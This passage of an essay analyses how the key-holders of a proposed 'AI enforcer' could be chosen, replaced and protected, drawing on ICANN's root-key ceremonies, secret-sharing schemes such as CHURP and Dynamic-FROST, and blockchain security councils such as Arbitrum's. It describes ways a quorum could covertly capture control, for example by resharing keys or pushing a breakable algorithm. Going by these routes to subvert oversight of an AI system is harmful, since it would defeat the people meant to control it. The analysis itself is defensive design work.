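In February 2020, staff couldn't open one of the safes for the fortieth ceremony. This was probably the failed safe lock that the officer writing for APNIC says caused a two-day delay. IANA lists the ceremony on 16 February, a Sunday. The procedure calls for forcing the safe open in front of the administrator and a witness, checking the contents, recording everything and repairing the lock, which is crude but sensible. The root zone didn't need the new signatures until 1 April, so there was plenty of time, and ICANN doesn't seem to have relaxed any important safeguard.

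The pandemic was a more serious test because it kept the officers from travelling, and the ceremony could not wait indefinitely. The signatures from February would expire in July. Without new ones by then, every resolver that checked signatures would have rejected the root zone, and its users would have lost access to most of the internet.

One of the two safeguards ICANN relaxed was the officers' physical presence. The current policy requires enough officers to attend in person for as long as the module is active, but ICANN says the pandemic temporarily forced all officers to attend remotely. Someone else must therefore have opened at least three of the boxes, presumably staff using keys the officers had sent them. If so, staff held every physical item they needed, and the officers could only watch.

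The other was the limit on signing in advance. Signatures normally can't expire more than 180 days ahead, which restricts the damage if a working key leaks. On 7 April ICANN changed its policy to allow extra signatures for later periods. The ceremony on 23 April produced nine months' worth instead of three, with some for use as late as March 2021. The next ceremony, in February 2021, covered another nine months. Under the current rules, ICANN must hold the extra signatures securely until they come within the usual limit.

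The decision rested with the organisations that run the system. A committee of the key's operator must approve every policy change, and the officers have no vote. ICANN's affiliate and Verisign, along with their senior managers, must now also consent to signing further ahead. But according to the policy's change log, IANA didn't define the storage rules and the level of approval until November 2020, more than six months after the ceremony that relied on the exception. The managers may well have agreed in April anyway.

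Relaxing the rules was almost certainly right, because the signatures would otherwise have lapsed. But it shows that a quorum's protection can depend on whoever declares the emergency. The key-holders of an AI enforcer could face a similar situation, and it would be much safer to decide beforehand which requirements can be suspended in an emergency, for how long and by whom. ICANN has since done some of this. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) has separate sections for unavailable officers, unavailable sites and a high risk that either will stay unavailable for a long time.

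### How ICANN chooses its own witnesses

Anyone can apply to be one of these volunteers, whom ICANN calls trusted community representatives, unless they belong to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* lists integrity, sound judgement and some understanding of the DNS, along with the goal of choosing people from many countries. ICANN pays them no salary but offers travel costs and a stipend. When a place falls vacant, its staff review the applications, run background checks and publish the names of the people they pick, but they keep their discussion of the candidates private.

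Officers have no fixed term. ICANN can dismiss an officer who attends no ceremony in a year. It can also require officers to retire after five years, normally starting with whoever has served longest, but it limits these retirements to one per regular ceremony. Recovery share holders have no term limit.

Replacing an officer is simple because it doesn't affect the root key. At a final ceremony, the outgoing officer and the administrator open the box, the newcomer checks the contents, and staff change the lock or assign another box. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* shows that ICANN has replaced 11 of the 14 officers since the start of 2022, including all seven at Culpeper. In February 2025 Amante Morales Alvaran of the Philippines and Siren Hofvander of Sweden took over two of the El Segundo boxes, and Lodrina Cherne of the United States joined at Culpeper that November. All three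 succeeded people who had served since 2010. Only one original officer, Subramanian Moonesamy of Mauritius, remains.

Three of the seven recovery share holders have also served since 2010. Another of the original seven, Dan Kaminsky, died in 2021, and IANA lists no successor until 2022. His death left six holders, one more than the five needed, so two further losses would have made the backups unreadable.

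ICANN chooses the people who are supposed to watch it, which is an obvious weakness. The limit on compulsory retirements helps a little. Each site normally hosts about two ceremonies a year, so forcing out three of its officers would take about a year, and ICANN would have to do it in public. But nobody outside ICANN can block an appointment, and if ICANN wanted compliant witnesses, it could probably get them by waiting for officers to resign. The long service of the first volunteers suggests that it hasn't tried.

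### Changing the root key

ICANN can't edit the copies of the public root key that resolvers store. To change the key, it first publishes the new key alongside the old one, signed with the old key. Resolvers that update automatically add the new key to their trusted keys after detecting it for 30 days. ICANN later starts signing with the new key, and some time after that it revokes the old one. It can postpone or reverse the change until it revokes the old key.

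ICANN planned the first change of the root key for October 2017. In the months before, some resolvers had begun to report which root keys they trusted, and the reports were confusing. According to Wessels and Arends (2026), *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, some resolvers reported keys the root had never used, while others seemed to have the new key on one occasion and only the old one on another. ICANN postponed the change for a year and used the time to contact software developers and resolver operators who hadn't updated. Its board approved a new date in September 2018, according to ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018), and the new key took over on 11 October. The internet community had agreed beforehand how much disruption would justify going back to the old key. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported only a few problems, and none suggested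 a failure close to that threshold.

ICANN had planned to change the key every three years, but the second change came much later, partly because of the pandemic. In 2023 ICANN generated a new key, then abandoned it because the manufacturer was about to stop supporting the hardware that stored it. Staff generated a replacement in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. By July 2026 more than 95% of the resolvers that reported their keys had adopted it.

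The new key replaced the old one on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, summarises the statement ICANN made four days later. ICANN said the change had gone ahead as planned, but it had received reports of some affected systems and was still assessing whether the change was connected to them. The change seems to have succeeded apart from a few local failures, although ICANN hadn't yet said how many. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, then delete it and generate the next one in April 2027.

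### The freedom to stop trusting the key

ICANN delayed the first change of the root key because of what it thought was happening on computers it didn't control. The stored root key is a "trust anchor", and *Root Zone Trust Anchor Publication* (2025), from the internet's standards organisation, the IETF, explains that the decision to trust such an anchor is made outside the system that relies on it. If ICANN signed a false directory, the operator of a resolver could immediately delete the root key without asking anyone. Enough operators acting together could adopt a different key, and ICANN's key would then go unused, however well it was guarded.

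This freedom is limited in practice. An operator who deletes the key loses the protection of the signatures until there is a replacement, and agreeing on one could take months. Many operators use the key that comes with their software. Wessels and Arends report that about 3.5% of the reporting resolvers still list the original root key, which ICANN revoked in 2019, so some operators evidently pay little attention to which keys they trust. Operators also can't respond to misuse of the key unless someone notices it. Outsiders would soon spot a false signature in the public root zone, but they might miss one that an attacker showed only to a single victim.

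Still, operators can stop relying on the key without permission from ICANN or any government, so foreign operators would at least have that option if the US government took control of it. Both ceremony sites are in the United States. The officer writing for APNIC worries that the US government could restrict access to them and shut out officers from other countries, and suggests considering another site, perhaps near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore.

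The builders of an AI enforcer could copy much of the ceremony's publicity by publishing each proposed amendment in advance, broadcasting the approval, and letting outsiders inspect the logs and the software. But a country or citizen subject to the enforcer couldn't delete the enforcer's public key and carry on as before. If a captured quorum approved a bad amendment on live video, everyone watching would know but would still have to obey it.

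## Replacing key-holders and algorithms in long-lived schemes

ICANN has replaced most of its crypto officers without changing the root key, because an officer's credential only activates the machine that stores the key. People who hold shares of a threshold key are harder to replace, since each has a piece of the secret and may have copied it. If an AI enforcer ran for a century, all its key-holders would have to be replaced several times, and thieves would have the whole century to steal keys.

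A thief can accumulate shares over many years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule is 3-of-5 and that the same thief has a 2% chance each year of stealing each key-holder's share. The thief has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing three shares in any one year, but a 74% chance of collecting three over 50 years if they keep every share they steal. They can then sign any amendment alone.

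If the key-holders could make their old shares useless every year, the thief would need to steal three shares within the same year, and the risk over 50 years would fall to about 0.4%. This assumes that the thefts are independent, but a flaw in a device that all five people use could expose every share on the same day.

### Refreshing the shares

In *Proactive secret sharing* (1995), Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues showed how to renew shares without changing the secret. The secret is the value of a polynomial at x = 0. The key-holders add a random polynomial that equals zero at that point, which changes the shares but leaves the secret the same.

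The worked example of Shamir's scheme used the polynomial 5 + 3x + 2x², modulo 17, with 5 as the secret. Adding 4x + x² gives 5 + 7x + 3x².

| Key-holder (x) | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| 5 | 2 | 11 | 13 |

Key-holders 1, 2 and 3 still have the weights 3, −3 and 1, and their new shares give 3 × 15 − 3 × 14 + 2 = 5. If a thief stole the first two shares before the refresh and the third after it, the same sum would give 3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + 2 = 26, which is 9 modulo 17, so the thief would get the wrong secret.

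The polynomial 4x + x² must stay secret from everyone, including the key-holders, because a thief who knew it could update the stolen shares. Each key-holder therefore picks a random polynomial with no constant term and privately sends everyone else its value at their x. They all add what they receive to their old shares. Each key-holder also publishes the same kind of check values used in FROST's key generation, which let the others confirm that the constant term is zero. Without that check, a saboteur could change the secret. If the others then deleted their old shares, the new shares would be consistent with each other but wouldn't match the group's public key, and nobody could ever sign again.

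Refreshing the shares doesn't stop a thief who still has access to a device, because the thief can read the new share. Someone has to find and remove intruders between refreshes, or at least replace the devices.

### Handing the key to new people

The same arithmetic can move a key to different people, a process cryptographers call resharing. Each member of a quorum of the old key-holders treats their share as a secret and divides it among the newcomers. Suppose key-holders 1, 2 and 3, whose shares are now 15, 14 and 2, want to hand the key over to A, B and C, who will work under a 2-of-3 rule.

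1. Each old key-holder picks a random polynomial whose constant term is their share. The new threshold is two, so a straight line is enough. They might pick 15 + 4x, 14 + 7x and 2 + x.
2. Each of them privately sends A the value at x = 1, B the value at x = 2 and C the value at x = 3.
3. Each newcomer multiplies the three pieces by the old key-holders' weights and adds up the results.
4. The old key-holders delete their shares.

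| | Weight | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From key-holder 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| From key-holder 2 | −3 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| From key-holder 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| New share | | 14 | 6 | 15 |

A's share, for example, is 3 × 2 − 3 × 4 + 3 = −3, or 14 modulo 17. Any two of the newcomers can now use the key, and nobody put the secret together at any stage. The weights for A and B are 2 and −1, which give 2 × 14 − 6 = 22, or 5 modulo 17.

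Key-holders 4 and 5 took no part in this and couldn't have prevented it, because any quorum large enough to sign is also large enough to give the key away. Outsiders wouldn't notice, since the public key and the signatures look the same as before. If an enforcer's rules said that vacant seats go to elected successors, a quorum could instead reshare the key with its friends, and the enforcer would still accept the new group's signatures. With a multisig, replacing a key-holder means visibly changing the enforcer's list of public keys.

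Engineers like resharing because the public key doesn't change. Cimatti and colleagues give the example of a blockchain whose validators jointly sign new blocks. If the validators switched to a new public key, every computer on the network would have to upgrade, and those that didn't would reject valid blocks. An enforcer would probably gain much less from keeping the same key, because its operators could update a list of keys on a limited number of machines.

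### CHURP and Dynamic-FROST

The simple handover works as long as everyone follows the instructions, but a dishonest key-holder could send the newcomers false pieces. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a handover that withstands such cheating, designed with blockchains in mind, where committee membership changes constantly. It divides time into fixed periods and, at the start of each, hands the secret to a committee that may overlap with the old one or be entirely new.

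CHURP's newcomers receive pieces of the existing secret before they refresh them, so an attacker who controls two people in the old committee and two in the new one would briefly have four pieces. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three are enough to recover the secret. CHURP avoids this by replacing Shamir's curve with a surface, B(x, y), whose height at (0, 0) is the secret. Slices of the surface in one direction give ordinary shares, any three of which determine the secret, but it takes five of the weaker shares given by slices in the other direction, so the attacker's four would not be enough.

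The old committee first sends the newcomers points, which they use to build the weaker shares, so the attacker learns nothing from its four pieces. The newcomers then add a random surface with height zero at (0, 0), which makes the old committee's shares incompatible with the new ones. Finally, they exchange points to convert the weaker shares into ordinary ones. The old committee can keep signing until the handover is complete.

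Cryptographic proofs accompany the pieces, so the newcomers can tell when something is wrong. The fast version of the protocol doesn't reveal who cheated. If it fails, the committee starts again with a slower version that posts every message on the blockchain, which lets it identify and expel the cheats. All this works if attackers control fewer than half of each committee and the old committee has enough members left. When three shares are enough to sign and two members may be corrupt, CHURP needs five old members to take part to be sure of finishing. A committee of exactly five would lose that guarantee if a member died or resigned before the handover, so it should start out larger.

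In tests with 1,001 members, the computation took about three minutes. Such speed hardly matters to seven human key-holders who might hand over once a year.

CHURP relies on messages arriving within a known time. *Long Live The Honey Badger*, by Yurek, Xiang and colleagues, describes a scheme that copes with delays of any length, but it tolerates corruption in fewer than a third of each committee, where CHURP allows fewer than half. An enforcer's key-holders could allow a week for each message, so CHURP's higher tolerance would probably suit them better.

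Cimatti and colleagues combined CHURP with FROST in a scheme called Dynamic-FROST. A group generates its key as in FROST, then builds a surface that contains its existing shares. It can then run CHURP at regular intervals and sign with FROST in between. Cimatti and colleagues describe Dynamic-FROST as the first scheme that lets a group making Schnorr signatures change both its members and its threshold while keeping the same public key and without relying on a dealer. They also prove that forging a signature remains infeasible.

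Publishing an extra share lowers the threshold by one. In the refreshed example, the value of the polynomial at x = 6 is 2. If everyone knew that, any two key-holders could use it as their third share. CHURP does something similar by adding imaginary members to the handover and making their shares public. To raise the threshold, the new committee adds a random polynomial with more terms. Adding an x³ term, for instance, would raise the number of shares needed to determine the secret from three to four.

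Protocols this new can contain serious mistakes. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had to revise the scheme in *Practical Silent Threshold Signatures and Silent Threshold Encryption for Dynamic Committees* after finding that a dishonest member could register a key chosen to cancel out other people's keys, a flaw another researcher had found independently. The repair uses the same kind of proof as FROST's key generation. An enforcer's designers would do well to choose methods that experts have tried to break for many years, even if newer ones are more elegant.

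### Former key-holders who keep their shares

All these schemes assume that attackers never control a quorum within a single period. A quorum that is corrupt even briefly can rebuild the private key and keep it despite any later refresh. If an enforcer had a new committee every year, and each committee had an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance of at least one corrupt committee in a century would be 63%.

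The schemes also assume that people delete their old shares. Maram and colleagues require the outgoing committee to do this, but no message can prove that somebody has no other copy. Refreshing changes the shares but not the secret, so a former quorum that kept its shares can still sign. In the example, key-holders 1, 2 and 3 could use their original shares to recover the secret, 5, decades after retiring. An enforcer would accept their amendment. Raising the threshold in the meantime wouldn't stop them, because their old shares still lie on the old polynomial.

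Retired key-holders may also be easier to bribe or rob than serving ones, because they have probably lost their guards and nobody is watching what they sign. Tamper-resistant devices that block the export of a share would help, as long as someone collects and destroys each device when its owner leaves.

Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures*, asked whether a group could avoid having to delete old shares. With ordinary computers it can't. If nobody deletes anything, each device still contains its share from the first year, so an attacker who breaks into a different device each year eventually has a full quorum of first-year shares.

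Cojocaru and colleagues found that quantum computers could get round this, even if the key-holders send each other only ordinary messages. Unlike a file, an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. The scheme relies on one-shot signatures, in which a quantum key can sign only one message. It also needs a demanding form of witness encryption, which locks data so that only someone who can prove a particular mathematical statement can open it. An extension would let the group use the secret without reassembling it, as threshold signing requires. The designers of an enforcer couldn't build the scheme with today's equipment.

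A multisig solves the problem without quantum computers. When a key-holder retires, the enforcer removes their public key from its list, and every copy of the private key becomes useless. The main risk is that someone restores an old backup of the enforcer, which would bring back the old list. A group that prefers threshold signatures can get most of this benefit by periodically generating a new key and using the old key to sign it, as ICANN does with the root key. That takes more work than resharing, but it seems worth the effort for an enforcer.

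### Who names the next committee

Resharing securely transfers power to a given list of new members, but it does not determine who should be on that list. Maram and colleagues treat the selection of committees as "out-of-scope". That is reasonable in a cryptography paper, but choosing the new members is the hardest part of replacing an enforcer's key-holders, and it remains to be solved by other means.

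Systems that already reshare their keys choose new key-holders in different ways. One such system is drand, a public service that publishes random numbers at short, regular intervals for uses such as lotteries. Around twenty organisations, including companies and universities, hold shares of its key, and each number comes from a threshold signature that more than half of them must help produce. When an organisation joins or leaves, the members reshare the key so that users can keep checking the numbers with the same public key. The existing members decide whom to admit. This works well for a group of volunteers with little reason to cheat, but a committee that picks its own successors can also keep out anyone who disagrees with it.

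The Internet Computer, a blockchain that runs programs for its users, divides its machines into groups that each share a key. A typical group has 13 machines, though the most sensitive one has about 40, and more than two-thirds of a group must contribute to a signature on its results. The groups reshare their keys frequently and automatically, even when no machine has joined or left. People who have locked up the blockchain's tokens vote on which machines belong to each group, and those with more tokens have more votes. Somebody who bought enough tokens could vote to fill a group with their own machines, and the automatic resharing would then give them the key.

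### Algorithms that stop being safe

Refreshing shares doesn't help if somebody can work out the private key from the public one, and the main evidence that nobody can is years of failed attacks. RSA, the oldest signature algorithm in wide use, dates from 1977, so no widely used algorithm has withstood attacks for even a century.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been present in the underlying mathematics. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards.

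Neither the companies nor the US government has named the algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. If that assumption is right, the problem affects the internet's root key, which uses RSA, and the usual versions of FROST, which use elliptic curves.

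New attacks on the quantum-resistant replacements also appeared in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, though no system in use depended on it. In November the company published a quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind ML-DSA, the standard that an enforcer's multisig could use today. A group of cryptographers reviewed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and found that against ML-DSA itself it takes vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. But the attack also shows that longer keys would add much less security than people had thought, and the reviewers expect it to improve.

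Some of this is reassuring, since cryptographers want weak schemes to fail early and in public. But it would be reckless to build an enforcer meant to last for centuries that could never change its signature algorithm. Anyone who broke the algorithm could forge any amendment, and nobody could fix the enforcer.

The US government has drawn a similar conclusion about its own systems. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the National Security Agency's advice of 2 December gives the ability to replace an algorithm the same importance as its strength. An executive order earlier in the year had already moved the federal deadline for switching to quantum-resistant algorithms from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027.

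### Whose keys the new algorithm recognises

An enforcer therefore needs some way to change its algorithm, and whoever controls that change can also replace the key-holders. A key made for the old algorithm doesn't work with the new one, and resharing can't help because it preserves the old key. Every key-holder needs a new key pair, and the enforcer needs a new list of public keys. Whoever writes that list decides whose signatures count from then on. They could enter the same seven people or seven of their allies, and the new algorithm would work either way.

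A more subtle attacker could leave all seven key-holders in place and propose a new algorithm that only the attacker knew how to break. If it were adopted, the attacker would in effect hold all seven keys, while everyone else would see an ordinary technical upgrade.

The key-holders have to approve the switch to a new algorithm with their old keys, before anyone can forge those keys' signatures. Once somebody can, the enforcer can't distinguish a genuine order to switch from a false one, and will presumably obey whichever arrives first. The key-holders therefore need to act on a warning, before anyone has demonstrated a practical attack.

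The events of December suggest that key-holders might have very little evidence. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and that NIST has said very little. Key-holders in that position would have to approve an urgent change to the most sensitive part of the enforcer on the word of an intelligence agency or an AI company. The warning might well be true, as this one appears to be. But a party that wanted to capture the enforcer could invent one, and the key-holders would find it hard to disprove.

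The key-holders would be under less pressure if the enforcer had used two unrelated algorithms from the start, a hybrid approach that CIRG recommends. Each key-holder would have two key pairs, perhaps one for ML-DSA and one for a scheme built from hash functions, and the enforcer would accept an amendment only if a quorum had signed it with both. If one algorithm failed, an attacker still couldn't forge signatures made with the other, and the key-holders could use that one to approve a replacement.

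The enforcer could also refuse any new public key that the same person's old key hadn't signed. A change of algorithm would then leave every seat with its current occupant, and replacing a key-holder would require a separate procedure. A key-holder could still endorse a key that belonged to someone else, and if a key-holder died before endorsing a new key, the seat would have to stay empty until the replacement procedure filled it. The rule would also need protection from amendment, since otherwise a quorum could repeal it and then replace the whole list of key-holders.

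## Councils that can change blockchain systems

Some blockchain systems already work much as an AI enforcer would. Software automatically applies a set of rules to every user, and a small group can rewrite the software. The blockchain records every change publicly, so outsiders can see how these groups have used their power.

### Changing a program that nobody can edit

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out under set conditions. Nobody can edit its code after publication, which reassures users but also makes every bug permanent. Developers usually get round this with two contracts. The first, called a proxy, holds the money and has the address that people use. It passes each request to the second, which contains the rules. To change the rules, someone publishes a new second contract and switches the proxy to it. A contract built this way is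 called upgradeable.

The proxy accepts this instruction only from one account, whose private key is the administrator key. If one developer holds that key, they can install rules that pay them all the money. Larger systems therefore tend to give the power to change the rules to a multisig, to a vote among people who own the system's tokens, or to both. Many also add a timelock, a compulsory delay between when a change is approved and when it takes effect. During the delay, anyone can read the change, and users who dislike it can withdraw their money.

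### The Arbitrum Security Council

Arbitrum One is a "layer 2", a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and regularly posts records to it. Owners of its ARB tokens vote on how to run it and together form the Arbitrum DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation). *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* gives both the token-holders and a Security Council of 12 people the power to replace the network's core software.

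| Route | Who must approve | Delay before the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency action by the council | 9 of 12 members | None |
| Ordinary action by the council, such as maintenance | 9 of 12 members | At least 18 days |
| Token-holders' proposal to change the software or the constitution | A majority of votes, with a minimum turnout | At least 18 days, after about two weeks of voting |

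The 18 days consist of eight days on Arbitrum, about a week in which anyone can dispute what Arbitrum has reported to Ethereum, and three days on Ethereum. Ordinary actions used to need seven signatures. According to Tally, a site for blockchain votes, token-holders chose to raise the number to nine during a discussion of how to meet an outside standard for such councils.

Six of the 12 seats come up for election every year, so a full term lasts about two years. Token-holders get one vote per token. Before the final vote, the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, checks the candidates and removes any who fail its compliance process. It can change its compliance policy for each election. During the last two weeks of voting, votes count for less the later they are cast, presumably to discourage last-minute attempts to swing the result.

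Someone who bought enough tokens to win all six seats in one election could block the council, since four refusals are enough. To control it, they would have to win at least three more seats a year later. The staggered elections therefore act rather like a timelock on the council's membership. Once they had nine seats, they could take the remaining three without another election, because nine members can remove a colleague and choose a replacement to serve until that seat's next election. Token-holders can also remove a member with five-sixths of the votes. The constitution advises against electing more than three people from one organisation, which would leave any organisation one member short of the four needed to block a decision.

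The council may skip the delay only in a true security emergency, and it must publish a report afterwards. The software checks for nine signatures but can't verify that there is an emergency. Token-holders can vote to abolish the council, but the vote and the delays take more than a month, so nine members determined to stay could presumably replace the voting software before then.

### Moving a thief's ether without the key

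On 18 April 2026 thieves took about $292 million from the KelpDAO project. They moved some of it to an address on Arbitrum One, where it became 30,766 ether (Ethereum's currency), worth about $71 million. Normally only someone with the private key to that address could have moved the ether, but the council moved it without the key on 21 April.

Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how. A contract called the Inbox, on Ethereum, passes messages to Arbitrum along with the sender's address. The council took three steps:

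1. It replaced the Inbox with a version that had one extra function, which could send a message in the name of any address.
2. It used that function to send an order in the thief's name, transferring the ether to a holding address.
3. It restored the original Inbox.

All three steps formed a single transaction, so either all took effect or none did, and nobody else could use the extra function in between. Arbitrum's developers wrote the transaction, and the council members checked it before signing. The council said releasing the money would need a further decision by Arbitrum's governance. The same nine members could presumably have moved it again by the same method, so users had to trust them to wait for that decision.

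The law firm Travers Smith reports in *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) that one member said the council had spent "countless hours" debating the technical, ethical and political questions, with input from law enforcement. The news site Parameter reports that the thief began trying to launder the remaining money within hours of the freeze, so a change that had to wait 18 days would have come too late. Parameter also quotes Patrick McCorry, the Arbitrum Foundation's head of research, who said the council's powers had always been visible and its members were "elected by token holders, not hand-picked by us".

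*Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* (Capozzalo and Russo, 2026) sets out the argument that followed. Defenders said that the money was on its way to North Korea, that the council had left ordinary users alone, and that a system able to recover stolen money should do so. "Decentralization is not a suicide pact," said Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly. Critics such as Michael Egorov, of the trading system Curve, replied that a network whose council can freeze anyone isn't neutral, and that the next target could be a dissident or whoever a court names. Several supporters of the freeze wrote on Arbitrum's forum that the council had no published criteria for using this power. Travers Smith adds that investigators could trace stolen money to the wrong address, in which case the council would take an innocent person's money.

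The critics are right about the extent of the power. The extra function worked on any address, and only the council's judgement limited it to one. Whether the constitution allowed the freeze is also debatable. Its example of an emergency is a critical vulnerability that could seriously compromise one of Arbitrum's chains, but the thieves had exploited a weakness in KelpDAO's arrangements, and Arbitrum was working normally. The constitution doesn't rule out other kinds of emergency, and the council evidently thought this was one, but nobody else had to agree. The council was deciding when a safeguard on its own power applied, as ICANN did when it relaxed its rules during the pandemic.

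Capozzalo and Russo propose rules, published in advance, that would let the council act only on objective triggers, such as published evidence linking the money to a sanctioned group. The action would be reversed automatically unless token-holders approved it within a fixed time. This would be an improvement, but it would leave more to judgement than it seems to, because somebody would still have to decide who controls an address. The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026) described the link between this theft and North Korea as unproven. Automatic reversal could also return the money to the thief if too few token-holders voted.

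### What token-holders and courts did next

The lending system Aave, KelpDAO and three other projects asked the token-holders to release the ether to compensate users. Before that could happen, Charlie Gerstein, a lawyer for people with US court judgments against North Korea, posted a restraining notice on Arbitrum's forum forbidding the DAO from moving the ether. He argued that if North Korea had stolen the ether, it was now North Korean property and could go towards the judgments, which total more than $877 million. Aave answered in court that a thief doesn't own what he steals.

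On 8 May the judge, Margaret Garnett, allowed the token-holders to vote and send the ether to Aave. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Aave had agreed that the restraint would still bind it, and token-holders backed the release with 182.2 million ARB, nearly 91% of the vote. The Defiant reported that the ruling left open who was entitled to the money. Five days later the judge postponed a hearing on Aave's request to unlock the money and asked for more legal argument, according to OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave’s Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026).

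The council used the method again on 30 October, after a much larger theft from the exchange Binance. It froze about 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, worth about $31 million at the prices quoted in Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). Binance asked the token-holders for the money. By 2 December its proposal had enough support to meet the minimum turnout, and voting was due to close two days later, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). The transfer is conditional on agreements to indemnify the council members, the foundation and the company that develops Arbitrum. A court in Abu Dhabi has given the holders of the stolen money six weeks to hand it over, and Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) lists the foundation among those affected.

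A court order to the DAO would have had no effect while only the thief could move the ether. The freeze gave the DAO control of the money, so judges could order the DAO to keep it or hand it over. Governments could put the same pressure on an enforcer's key-holders, especially if they all lived in one country. This could help restrain key-holders who abuse their power, but it would also let a government that controlled the courts control the key-holders.

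### Compound's seven days

Compound, a system for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency, had the opposite problem in 2021. Every change had to go through a review, a token-holder vote and a timelock, and nobody could skip the delay. At the end of September, an update called Proposal 62 introduced a bug that paid some users far too many COMP tokens, which Compound gives out as rewards. According to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, any fix would take at least seven days.

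On 1 October, *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users* (Morris, 2021) put the mistaken payments at more than $90 million, slightly below Blockworks' figure. NewsBTC reported that about 280,000 tokens were at risk at that stage. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, could not stop the payments, so he asked recipients to return the money. He said they could keep 10% if they did, and warned that otherwise the payments would be reported to the tax authorities as income.

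Compound's newsletter records that a proposal to pause the rewards was cancelled on 6 October. The repair took effect on 8 October after a vote of 1,037,107 to 0. The delay therefore resolved no disagreement and only left the bug in place for longer. The timelock was meant to give people time to spot bad code, but it hadn't prevented the original mistake, which reviewers missed. A delay helps only if somebody competent reads the change while it is pending.

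Leshner denied that the episode cast doubt on whether such systems could operate safely. He has a point, because a delay that is expensive in one emergency may still be worth having. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has an urgent bug once every ten years and each day without a repair costs $10 million. A seven-day delay then costs an average of $7 million a year. Suppose also a 1% chance each year that someone gets hold of the administrator keys and tries to take $2 billion, and that the delay would let users withdraw three-quarters of it in time. The delay then saves an average of $15 million a year, about twice its cost.

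This calculation depends on users being able to leave. People subject to an AI enforcer couldn't leave, so a delay would help them only if somebody could cancel a bad amendment before it took effect. ENS DAO, which runs a system of readable names for Ethereum addresses, has a council with only this power. Any four of its eight members can cancel a malicious proposal. Someone who captured the council could block every proposal, including one to abolish it. The designers therefore let anyone remove the council's power after two years.

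In a third case, in May 2026, a delay and a council together protected Arbitrum better than either could have alone. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) for 24 May describes a flaw that would have let anyone cut the link through which token-holders' decisions reach Ethereum. An attacker's message would have had to wait seven days, but the delay didn't apply to the council, which blocked the attack about 66 hours after learning of the flaw.

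An enforcer could combine these approaches without giving its key-holders such a broad emergency power. It could let them suspend a new rule or restore the last approved version at once, but make them wait before introducing anything new. That might have prevented much of Compound's loss, but it wouldn't have let the council recover the stolen ether, which required new code that the token-holders had never approved.

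### L2BEAT's criteria

L2BEAT, a website that analyses layer-2 networks, publishes the best-known standard for these councils. The standard sorts networks into three stages, based on a 2022 proposal by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. L2BEAT says that a few parties fully control a Stage 0 network, code fully controls a Stage 2 network, and Stage 1 is in between.

For Stage 1, L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* requires a council of at least eight people, at least 75% of whom must approve any change. Members from the same organisation count as one, and all members' names or pseudonyms must be public. Anyone else who can change the software must first give users at least seven days to leave. According to Bankless, at least 26% of the council must also be independent of the network's core team, which is just enough to block a change.

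Stage 2 raises the notice period to 30 days and restricts the council to errors that the software itself can detect, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other. Arbitrum's council couldn't have frozen the stolen ether under that rule, because Arbitrum's software hadn't made an error. The restriction would be harder to apply to an AI enforcer, because recognising that an enforcer has misread a treaty takes judgement, which a program doesn't need to detect contradictory proofs.

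L2BEAT tightened its Stage 1 rule after noticing that a council can do harm by failing to act. The *Stages update* gives the example of a network run by the OP Foundation, which could have submitted a false record of who owned what. Ten of the 13 council members would have had to agree within seven days to overturn it. If the foundation had bribed four members to do nothing, the other nine would have been too few, and it could have stolen all the money. Raising the threshold to 13 would have made this easier, because one bribe would have been enough. The revised rule requires that no one can force through a false withdrawal, or block a genuine one indefinitely, without compromising at least 75% of the council.

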